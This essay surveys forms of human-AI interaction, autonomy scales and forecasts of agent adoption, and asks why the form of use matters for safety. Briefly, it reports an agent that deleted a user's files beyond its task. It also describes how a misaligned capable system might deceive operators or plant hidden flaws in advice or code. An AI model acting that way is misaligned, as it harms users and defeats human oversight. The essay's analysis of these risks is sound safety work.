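# How AI will be built into human life: forecasts of the forms of human-AI interaction and why they matter for safety

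## What forms can the joining of people and AI take?

A person may type a question into an artificial intelligence (AI) system and read the answer, talk to a chatbot for company, or hand over a whole job and come back when it is finished. Each of these is an *interaction form*, an arrangement that determines who starts a task, who decides, who acts, and how closely and continuously the person and system are linked.

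Engineers have classified the ways people and machines work together since the 1970s, when they were studying underwater robots. Economists and AI researchers now also try to forecast which forms will become common. The form matters for safety because the same mistake has different consequences in different forms. If a chatbot writes faulty code, the code does harm only if somebody runs it, but an *agent*, which plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction, can run the code itself without anybody checking it.

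### Capability, autonomy and use

*Capability* is what an AI system can do in tests. *Autonomy* is how far its designers have set it up to act without human involvement. *Use* is what people actually let it do, which capability and autonomy don't determine.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that capability and autonomy should be treated separately. An agent that scores well on every test still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They accept that capability influences autonomy, but argue that developers can still choose how much autonomy to give a system of any ability.

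People can give an AI system less autonomy than it could handle. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic concluded that this was happening with its Claude models, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". It studied its programming agent, Claude Code, between late 2025 and early 2026, and found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. METR, an independent evaluator, had meanwhile estimated that one Claude model from that period had a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

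The five-hour figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because it measures how long a human would need, and a model may need far less time. The better evidence is that the longest stretches lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Something besides capability probably contributed, such as users' growing trust or improvements to the product.

The same distinction applies to predictions. "By 2028 AI will be able to prepare a company's tax return" is a forecast of capability, while "By 2028 most small companies will file returns that no accountant has read" is an *integration forecast*, a prediction of how, where and how widely people will use AI. That use depends on prices, law and habit as well as on the models, so someone could be right about capability and still be wrong about the economy. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model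 of the American economy in 2030, readers enter separate guesses for how capable AI will be and how extensively the economy will use it.

### The forms

Feng and colleagues use one example throughout their essay, in which a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The example also illustrates how most of the forms differ.

A *tool*, such as a spreadsheet or a search engine, performs one operation at a time on command, while the user does the research. An *assistant* responds to requests in ordinary language. It might summarize a report or explain a statistic, and then it waits for the next request. An *agent* takes a goal and works out the steps, searching, downloading data and writing without a new instruction each time. When many agents share the work, one may search the literature while another analyzes the data,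 and the person who made the request may never interact with most of them.

A *companion* is an AI that someone uses for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship, so the example of writing a report doesn't fit it well. *Cyborg coupling* is joint work so close that nobody could easily separate the human's contribution from the AI's. It doesn't require a device in the body. An economist is already close to it when they draft the report half a sentence at a time, a model completes each sentence, and they rewrite what the model produced. A patient is also close to it when an implant turns their brain signals into speech with the help of a language model that predicts the intended words.

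| Form | Who starts | Who decides | Who acts | The link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The person | The person | The person, through the software | Lasts as long as the operation |
| Assistant | The person, by asking | The person, often on the system's suggestion | Mostly the person | Turn by turn |
| Companion | Either | Often there is nothing to decide | Both, by talking | Loose at any moment, but it can last for years |
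| Cyborg coupling | Hard to say | Both at once | Both at once | Near-continuous |
| Single agent | The person, by setting a goal | The system, within limits | The system | At checkpoints, or only at the end |
| Many agents | A person, an event or another agent | Mostly the agents | The agents | The person sees a fraction of the work |

The last row already describes some workplaces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even nontechnical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it sells the agents, but employees would have as much to read anywhere that agents did this much work per person.

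*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", and the leading companies define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that a language model direct its own process and choose its own tools. A fixed script that calls a language model at each step could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so a count of agents in use depends heavily on the definition used.

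*Augmentation* and *automation* describe what happens to the person's part in the work. In augmentation, the AI helps a person do more, but the person still works fairly closely with it and does at least part of the starting, deciding and acting. In automation, the AI does the task and the person mainly receives the result. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, distinguishes the two as collaborating with the model and delegating to it.

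Augmentation and automation describe how people use AI, so the same product can be used for both. A user who reads an assistant's summary of the labor-market studies, disputes it and goes back to the data is using AI for augmentation, while one who pastes the summary into a slide unread has automated the reading. Most jobs will probably mix the two. In Anthropic's scenario model, a nurse's job is a bundle of tasks, and AI augments some, automates others, leaves some unchanged and creates a few new ones.

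### Scales of automation

The best-known attempt to rank such arrangements came from undersea engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how a human operator and a computer could jointly control a remote vehicle and its mechanical arm. At level 1 of its ten-level scale, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 10, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.

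The scale measures how much of the deciding the computer has taken over and how much the person learns about it. It does not capture a distinction that Sheridan's group at MIT drew in the same period between *sharing* control, where person and computer work on the same task at once, and *trading* it, where one hands the task to the other. In one of the group's examples of trading, an operator records a routine for a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, then runs the routine with one button. The operator can take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. A single number on the scale conveys little about how control changes hands here or how easily the operator can take it back.

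A single scale of levels also treats a task as an undivided whole. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level. For the research request, a system might search the databases alone, share the analysis with the user, and leave the conclusions to the user. This describes the division of labor in far more detail, but it works only for tasks that can be split into stages.

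Others have since built scales for new machines. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace these scales from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation to "Levels of AGI", which ties autonomy to risk. They then turn to Feng and colleagues, who rank agents by the role left to the user.

### One request under five roles

Feng and colleagues hold the model, its tools and the computer fixed, and change only the user's role.

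At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarizes the report on the screen on request, and offers to complete lines of code while the user plots a dataset. The user sees everything, since it is their own work, and has little to stop because no suggestion takes effect until they accept it.

At level 2, the user is a *collaborator* who gets a draft plan and edits it directly. The agent then reads and summarizes reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides to skip the article. Both record their findings in a shared document. If the agent starts repeating the same search or inventing references, the user can immediately take over its part of the work.

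That power to take over may disappear at level 3, where the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*. A user who dislikes the plan can't rewrite it and must ask the agent for a new version. The agent asks the user which parts of the literature deserve closer reading and checks its references with them. The user can watch the agent write, comment on the document, pause the agent and have it redo a step.

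At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked or an action needs approval. The user can list those actions beforehand, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan for information only. It picks the datasets itself and asks for a password or an access key when it needs one. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual format with bullet points, which the user can refuse, whereas a level 3 agent might have asked what the report should look like. People who answer only yes-or-no questions may stop reading them, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems at this level.

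At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The user submits a request and receives a finished report with code and figures. While the AI works, the user can read an activity log but can intervene only with an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

Some real products do not document even a way to stop them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four others that run autonomously, though they may have a stop control that the documentation omits.

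The five levels measure how much user involvement a developer has designed into an agent, and it is not obvious how an outsider would check that. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on test tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This procedure seems to reintroduce capability as a factor. If two agents had identical controls, the one with the better model would pass with less help and receive a higher level, although both give their users the same role. The confusion could matter in practice because Feng and colleagues also want certificates that cap an agent's autonomy.

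The user's role is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. Liu and colleagues use the five levels to help sort companies' agents by risk, but they also score eleven properties besides autonomy, including how many systems the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

The scales of 1978, 2000 and 2025 all start from a task, so they do not fit companionship or implants. A companion's user has no task to hand over, and the five roles do not distinguish ten minutes of chat from a year of nightly conversation. An implant does involve a task, as do the economist's half-finished sentences, but it may be impossible to say which party decided.

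### One product, several forms

New forms have so far not replaced the old ones. The index by Staufer and colleagues contains 12 chat applications, 13 platforms for automating business work and 5 agents that operate a browser or a device. The chat-first assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and the browser agents at 4 to 5. For instance, once a user sends a request in Perplexity's Comet browser, they cannot easily steer the agent until it finishes.

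A single product can cover much of this range. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" modes, which search and write at length, at levels 3 to 5. An economist with the request about generative AI could ask a chatbot to define a term, start a deep-research run and leave it unattended, then work through the draft with the chatbot paragraph by paragraph. Within an hour, the economist would have been something like an operator, an observer and a collaborator.

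That sameness causes problems. Staufer and colleagues point out that people may not anticipate when a request to a chat agent will set off real actions on the web. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

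On business platforms, a person's role can differ between setting up an agent and running it. On HubSpot's Breeze, an employee sets up an agent at levels 1 to 3, filling in templates and choosing which actions need approval. The finished agent can then run at level 5 whenever a record in the company's database changes. Nobody makes a request at that moment, and the employee may have written the instructions months before.

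## Why does the form of use change the risk, and why forecast it?

The same language model could run a chatbot that waits for the next question and an agent that acts whenever a database record changes. The two would fail in different ways, and different people would notice. The scales from Sheridan, Parasuraman, Feng and their colleagues rank such arrangements by who does what, but don't list the dangers at each rank.

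In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) gave a forecast and a set of risks for each form of human-AI interaction. This Google DeepMind paper introduced the "Levels of AGI", which Liu and colleagues trace back to the undersea scales. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

### What capability settles

According to Morris and colleagues, increasing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A model must be able to follow a conversation before it can give advice in one, but once it can, designers and users still have to choose between this new form of use and the less autonomous ones. In their example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will have reasons to use one that can't, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test, enjoying the drive, or getting home in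 weather the sensors can't handle.

The form of use also affects how much of a model's ability reaches its users. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw better than most people, but might perform a grade lower in practice. Most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work, and skilled users were selling prompts to others.

Forecasting which capability makes which form of use possible requires a measure of capability. "Levels of AGI" compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A narrow system is graded on one kind of task, and a general system on most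 cognitive tasks. The paper grades the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

Here, "unlock" means the grade at which people could possibly, or would probably, deploy and adopt a form successfully. The table based on this definition is therefore a set of integration forecasts that later events can test.

### Six levels and their risks

The role names in the table describe the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues' role names describe the user. So a "consultant" below is an AI system that someone consults.

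| Level | Role of the AI | An example from Morris and colleagues | Grade that makes the form likely | Risks it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Sketching with pencil on paper | None | Only those that exist already |
| 1 | Tool | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2 | Consultant | Having a language model summarize documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
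| 3 | Collaborator | Socializing with AI-generated personalities | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as human; rapid societal change |
| 4 | Expert | Advancing science with a protein-folding system | Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui; mass job losses; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5 | Agent | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

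Morris and colleagues include level 0 because they want people to keep it as an option, for instance in education and exams. At level 1 the person controls the whole task and gives the dull parts to the software. The risk comes from relying on the software. A writer who accepts every correction may eventually stop noticing errors without help.

At level 2 the AI contributes something substantial, but only when a person asks it to. Over-trust is harmful here because someone who reads a summary instead of the documents can't easily see what the summary left out. The other two risks are easier to understand from another of the paper's examples for this level, a recommender system that supplies most of a person's entertainment. Whoever controls such a system can influence what that person sees next, and so, over months, what they believe.

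Level 3 is joint work between equals, such as training at chess with a program that plays and analyzes. It can also include companions, which the task-based scales leave out. The risk with companions is anthropomorphization, where people treat the system as human and may form one-sided relationships with it.

At level 4 the AI leads, while people give feedback or do subtasks. Most of the dangers come from the system working well. If it does the job better than the staff, they may lose their jobs, and people in general may lose some of their sense of purpose or of being special.

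Level 5 is full autonomy. A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its designers or users didn't intend, and if nobody is following its steps, it can make a lot of progress toward those goals before anyone finds out. Morris and colleagues don't explain how agents would concentrate power, but one fairly obvious way is that an organization whose agents do the work depends less on employees, who might have refused to do some of it.

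The definition of level 5, in the last row, assumes a system that acts "in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and knows when to consult people. Strictly speaking, a misaligned agent would not qualify for this level, even though misalignment is listed as its leading risk. The risk makes sense only if people grant full autonomy to systems that shouldn't have it, so listing it is a prediction about what people will do.

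The table gives example risks, without probabilities or evidence, and a risk listed in one row can also apply to others. For example, people can trust an agent too much, just as they can a consultant. It is also hard to tell how much of each risk comes from the form of use. Morris and colleagues link job losses to level 4 in the table, but to Expert-grade capability elsewhere in the paper. They expect capability and autonomy to rise together, so the table can't be used to separate their effects.

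### Personal agents went on sale early

In the last row, Morris and colleagues marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and expected them to need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. For levels 1 to 4, but not level 5, they also named a less demanding system, with a lower grade or a narrower range of tasks, that might already make that form of use possible.

OpenAI began selling an agent 16 months after the September 2023 assessment. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (January 23, 2025) announced a "research preview" of a system that used its own web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it. Operator was clearly not in the top 1% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, since OpenAI listed creating slideshows and managing calendars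 among the tasks it had trouble with. In July, OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT.

Personal agents reached a mass market in the fall of 2026. Meta announced its agent, Muse, on September 8 with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, as Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains, and makes unprompted suggestions. OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, at first for Pro subscribers only. It extended Dots to Plus subscribers on December 2 at no extra cost, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). Anthropic has been more cautious with its agent, Claude Duet, which CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes as a preview with a waitlist for paying customers.

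There is real demand for this kind of assistant. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, noted that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but thought most people had no idea what to do with it. Models had also become far stronger by then, so Operator is the better test of the forecast.

One defense of the forecast is that none of these products is fully autonomous. Operator was supposed to ask before it submitted an order or sent an email. It handed the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details, and OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions. Muse also checks with its user before purchases and emails. Lassiter and Bent, citing work by Jovanović and Campbell, say that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. On this reading, Morris and colleagues were right about complete autonomy, and their table only lacked a row for an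 agent that works alone until something important comes up.

On this defense, the forecast is correct as worded but still not very useful. A legislator who relied on the table in 2023 would have expected personal agents to arrive only after AI had overtaken nearly all skilled people, and might have put off dealing with the risks of those agents. In fact, OpenAI sold a supervised agent that still struggled with calendars. Capability seems to limit how well a form works more than it limits when a company will offer it. One forecast about one form doesn't discredit the whole table, but this one predicted agents too late, and errors in that direction leave people less time to prepare.

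### The same model in two products

Data on real use can at least suggest that the form matters apart from the model, which Morris and colleagues' table can't show. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic compared its programming agent, Claude Code, with its ordinary chat and Cowork (a product for longer tasks) combined. It rated how much Claude decided for itself in each session, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because it leaves many choices open.

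Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output. The gap averaged 0.37 points across all sessions and 0.53 for scripts and code snippets. About a third of the overall gap arose because people made different things with the different products, and the rest because they delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code. For example, requests for blog posts were similar across products, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

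Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining this gap. Claude Code users did tend to have better models, with 54% of their sessions running on Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic compared only sessions on its Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained, about seven tenths of the original.

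That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data, because users choose their product. A person who already means to hand over the whole blog post may open Claude Code for that reason, so part of the gap may reflect the person rather than the product. Measuring that part would require an experiment that assigned people to products at random. The figure may also be too low, because Cowork can work alone for hours and including it with chat probably narrows the gap.

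The average gap is modest, less than a tenth of the scale's range, and it measures latitude, not harm. The blog posts illustrate the risk better. Each of those 13 rounds gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake, and using a single prompt removes nearly all of those chances.

### How the form multiplies errors

An AI consultant's mistake normally has effects only if a person acts on it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, uses this condition to define one of its lower permission levels, at which an agent may only make recommendations.

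A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model errs 1% of the time, however people use it. As a consultant, it gives 50 answers a day and makes 0.5 errors on average. Its user reads every answer and catches 80% of the errors, so 0.1 errors a day get through.

The same model, with the same error rate, now works as an agent and takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them wrong. People review 5% of the actions, as carefully as before. On average, the reviewed actions include 0.5 errors a day, and reviewers catch 0.4. The other 9.6 errors get through, which is 96 times as many as before.

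In general, the number of errors that pass is *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the error rate, *r* the share of outputs that people review and *c* the share of errors they catch in review. The agent lets through 96 times as many errors as the consultant because it does 20 times as many things and each of its errors is 4.8 times as likely to pass. Even if people reviewed all 1,000 actions, 2 errors a day would still pass. If review stayed the same, the agent would have to err about once in 9,600 actions, instead of once in 100, to let through as few errors as the consultant.

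This comparison is unfair to the agent in some respects. The agent gets far more done, so its users may accept more errors, and an error in a single action may matter less than one in a whole answer. Its designers can also have people review the actions that matter most, as Meta and OpenAI do with emails and purchases. But even if the reviewed 5% of actions contained half of all errors, 6 errors a day would go unreviewed.

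In other respects, the numbers make the agent look better than it is. An early mistake can spoil the steps built on it, and some actions are hard to undo. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and that, by her account, it then deleted files from her computer. People are also unlikely to review a stream of small actions as carefully as they read answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it submitted. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic suspects that many approved them by reflex. Meta's executives told Axios that they had the same worry about Muse, so it lets low-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorized them.

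### Why forecast the form

If the danger depends on the form, a society that prepares for the wrong form protects itself badly. Preparation is slow, so a society that waits to see which form wins may prepare too late. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text they had designed around specific uses.

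Forms of use can change substantially within a year. According to Anthropic, most use of Claude in mid-2025 was still conversation, but a year later it increasingly consisted of long-running tasks. Anthropic's own researchers were partly unprepared, because they had built their methods around chat transcripts, which no longer captured how people used the product. Safety tests can become outdated in the same way. A test of whether a chatbot gives harmful advice reveals little about whether an agent will delete the wrong files, and developing and checking a new test takes time.

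Waiting also makes a form of use harder to change, because people and companies build around it. Muse already comes with a virtual computer for each user, and Meta has arranged for the payment service Link to issue it one-time card numbers, so that it can shop without access to the user's real ones. Once enough shops, banks and employers have adapted to customers who are agents, a government that wanted to bring people back into the process would have to undo much of that work. Workers who no longer practice a task may also be unable to take it back. The outcome is not certain, though. Axios notes that the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Refusing agents is probably much easier now than it will be when half of customers use them.

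A forecast is useful only if it can change what somebody does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a foundation can fund only one of two measures. Measure A teaches people to check a chatbot's answers. It prevents 10 units of harm if assistants become the main form of use, but only 2 if agents do. Measure B develops ways to log and stop agents. It prevents 1 unit of harm if assistants become the main form and 12 if agents do.

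Let *p* be the probability that assistants prevail. Measure A then averts 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) units on average, or 2 + 8*p*. Measure B averts *p* + 12(1 − *p*), or 12 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10/19, about 0.53. The foundation should choose A if *p* is higher than that and B if it is lower.

If the foundation had no idea which form would win, it might set *p* at 0.5, choose B and expect to avert 6.5 units. If it could know the outcome beforehand, it would choose A in one case and B in the other and avert 11 units on average. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth 4.5 units, more than two thirds of the 6.5 it could expect without one. Real forecasts are worth less, and some are worth nothing because they don't change the decision. If evidence lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.7, for example, the foundation would still choose A.

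Assistants and agents will almost certainly coexist, so saying that one will "prevail" is a simplification. The calculation still holds if *p* is the share of use that goes to assistants and harm rises in proportion to use. It also assumes that the foundation's choice doesn't affect *p*, but good controls on agents, for example, might make people more willing to use them.

### Would a dangerous system be dangerous in any form?

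Many people who worry about AI catastrophe would argue that focusing on the form of use misses the main danger, because if a system is very capable and misaligned, it hardly matters whether people chat with it or give it a browser. Morris and colleagues partly support this view. They expect concerns about extreme risks to emerge mostly at the Exceptional and superintelligent levels of capability, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them while pursuing a badly specified goal.

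Such a system could do harm as a consultant, without being an agent. It could recommend a plan with a flaw that no reader could find, or write a program with a hidden weakness that someone else then installs. The consultant in the calculation was fairly safe because its user caught 80% of its mistakes, but those mistakes were unintentional. If a system cleverer than its user made mistakes deliberately, the user could catch close to none of them.

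Even when a system is dangerous, its form of use affects how many chances it gets to do harm and how quickly it can use them. An AI consultant needs a person to carry out each step, and that person may hesitate, ask a colleague or just be slow. An agent that already has the logins and a payment card can act without anyone's help. Restricting a dangerous system to giving advice would therefore give people more time, and perhaps some evidence that something was wrong. The restriction would help less as the system became more persuasive, and probably very little if it could talk almost anyone into almost anything. At that extreme, it seems that only work on the system's goals, or a decision not to build it, would help much.

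However, much of the harm in the table can occur without such a system. People can lose skills by relying on a tool that works as intended, and they can trust a summary that is wrong but not deceptive. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from systems below the Expert grade to come mainly from how people use them, and people use an assistant differently from an agent.

The objection holds only in some cases if the foundation can also choose measure C, research on aligning the model itself, which averts 8 units of harm whichever form prevails. C is then the best choice when the probability of assistants lies between about 0.36 and 0.75. Outside that range the foundation should choose B or A, so a forecast of the form can still change its decision. If C averted more than 12 units, it would be the best choice at every probability, and the foundation could ignore the forecast. Someone who expects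 nearly all of the harm to come from systems that no form would contain should give C a value that high.

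## What did earlier researchers expect, and how did it turn out?

The foundation's calculation is useful only if someone can predict which form of use is coming. Researchers have tried to since at least 1960, when a typical computer filled a room and its users came back later for a printout. Many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Some gave dates, while others described a way of using computers without saying when it would arrive. One group said explicitly that it wasn't making predictions.

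### Partners in thinking

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider predicted that people and computers would soon think through problems together. His main evidence was a record he kept of his working hours in 1957, when he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making their figures comparable and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

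He wanted the computer to search, calculate and plot, while the person set the goals, suggested hypotheses and judged the results. He expected that in many operations the two contributions would be hard to separate, so he was describing cyborg coupling without using the term. He didn't count the automated military systems of his day as partnerships, because their operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

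Licklider got the 85% figure by observing only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. If the figure is right, it limits how much such a partnership could speed up his work. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, the other 15% of the work would take as long as before, so he could get through at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as many problems. He could exceed that limit only if the machine also did some of the thinking. If it did the preparation ten times as fast, each problem would take 0.15 + 0.085 = 0.235 of the original time, so he could get through about 4.3 times as many.

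Licklider expected machines to think without human partners eventually. An Air Force study group had estimated that they wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He suggested that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Almost no outcome could contradict a range that wide. His five-year estimate is easier to check, and it was far too short for the partner he wanted, which would help formulate problems and point out flaws in reasoning. Spreadsheets and search engines took over much of the preparatory work decades ago, but computers that could criticize an argument in ordinary language reached the public only in the 2020s.

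Licklider's forecast about networks was much better. He imagined that in 10 or 15 years there would be "thinking centers", each combining a library with a shared computer, and that fast lines could connect them. The Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, linked its first computers in 1969. Licklider had been the first director of the Pentagon office behind it, and *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how his idea of networked thinking centers helped lead to it. He was wrong about who would use computers, though. He thought a company president would want a partnership with a computer only as a hobby, and that specialists would operate the computers in business offices.

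In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought that a person's effectiveness depended on their concepts, methods and training as well as their tools. One of his examples was an imaginary writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages from old drafts. Faster typing would help its user somewhat, but a new method of writing, in which they could try out many arrangements of the same text, would help more. In a shorter version published in 1963, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he argued that such improvements were urgent because the complexity of humanity's problems was growing even faster than its population and output.

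Engelbart's argument gave no dates, so we can judge only the form he predicted. He demonstrated an early version of it himself in 1968, and word processing, linked documents and shared editing all became ordinary. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* credits him with being the first to apply computers to what people later called "knowledge work". In *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, the same institute says people have realized very little of his program's potential. The institute is devoted to his ideas and would probably say this regardless, but it has a point, because software companies sold the tools to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom got little training and kept their old methods.

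Engelbart's unit of analysis is still useful for AI. It explains why skilled prompt writers got better pictures from DALL-E 2 than most people did, although everyone used the same model.

### Merging with the machine

Clynes and Kline coined the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960) for a person with artificial parts that help regulate the body without conscious attention, so the word originally had little to do with thinking. They wanted to adapt astronauts to space instead of surrounding them with an artificial atmosphere, which they compared to a fish carrying a little water onto land. They argued that an astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment just to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine".

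In one of Clynes and Kline's designs, a sensor measures the astronaut's blood pressure, and a controller compares it with the value that suits the conditions and adjusts how much of a drug an implanted pump releases. Suitable pumps already existed, and a photograph in the article shows a rat with one under its skin. Clynes and Kline also proposed a device to replace the lungs. For astronauts who became psychotic and refused medication, they suggested a pump that a crewmate or someone on Earth could trigger.

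Clynes and Kline proposed adapting astronauts' bodies to space, but astronauts still live in cabins and suits full of air. The feedback loop they described became common in medicine instead, for instance in insulin pumps that adjust the dose to readings from a glucose sensor. The meaning of "cyborg" has also changed. Their cyborg kept machinery out of conscious thought, leaving the person "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel", whereas in cyborg coupling the machine takes part in the thinking.

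In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected people to merge with machines to think better. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" to it than AI alone. He reasoned that AI researchers would have to figure out what a mind is and then build one, while anyone amplifying human intelligence could start from a working mind, for which evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

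Vinge's forecast period runs until 2030, but he seems to have been wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI. He expected AI to be hard because developers would first have to work out what a mind is. They trained large networks on human writing without doing that, and since then the networks have gained new abilities far faster than human brains have. One could defend Vinge by saying that a model trained on human writing also builds on what evolution had solved, but that would make the two approaches hard to tell apart, and it would be hard to judge which was easier.

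His smaller suggestions fared better. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and Garry Kasparov played in such an event in 1998. He wanted people to have computer access away from their desks. He also thought even a slow link to the brain would help stroke patients, and today's speech implants are meant to help them too.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he gave up that hope while writing. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals could form a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. This was an early argument that keeping a human inside a system doesn't necessarily make it safe.

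### Control or delegation

In 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated in public whether people should keep operating their software by hand or let it act for them. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate. Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, in which users point at objects on the screen, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. Maes proposed *software agents* that would learn a user's interests, take the initiative and keep running while the user did something else.

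Shneiderman showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by their age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug but turned out to come from drug raids, after which officials had processed everyone arrested on the same day as a group. He doubted anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a viewer might notice. He also thought users who controlled their software would take responsibility for what they did with it.

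Maes replied that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate. She also argued that the web was too unstructured to display in this way, and that many new users couldn't even program a video recorder. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where agents traded secondhand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out on the price until nearly two months had passed. The agent would then negotiate with other people's agents.

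The two moved closer as they argued. Maes said that agents complement a good interface and that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms as long as they worked "below the table" and the screen stayed predictable. For about the next 25 years, most people used something close to that compromise, tapping icons while recommendation algorithms, which Maes's Firefly had pioneered, picked films and music. Her argument about overload has also held up, since it fits the demand for Muse and similar agents.

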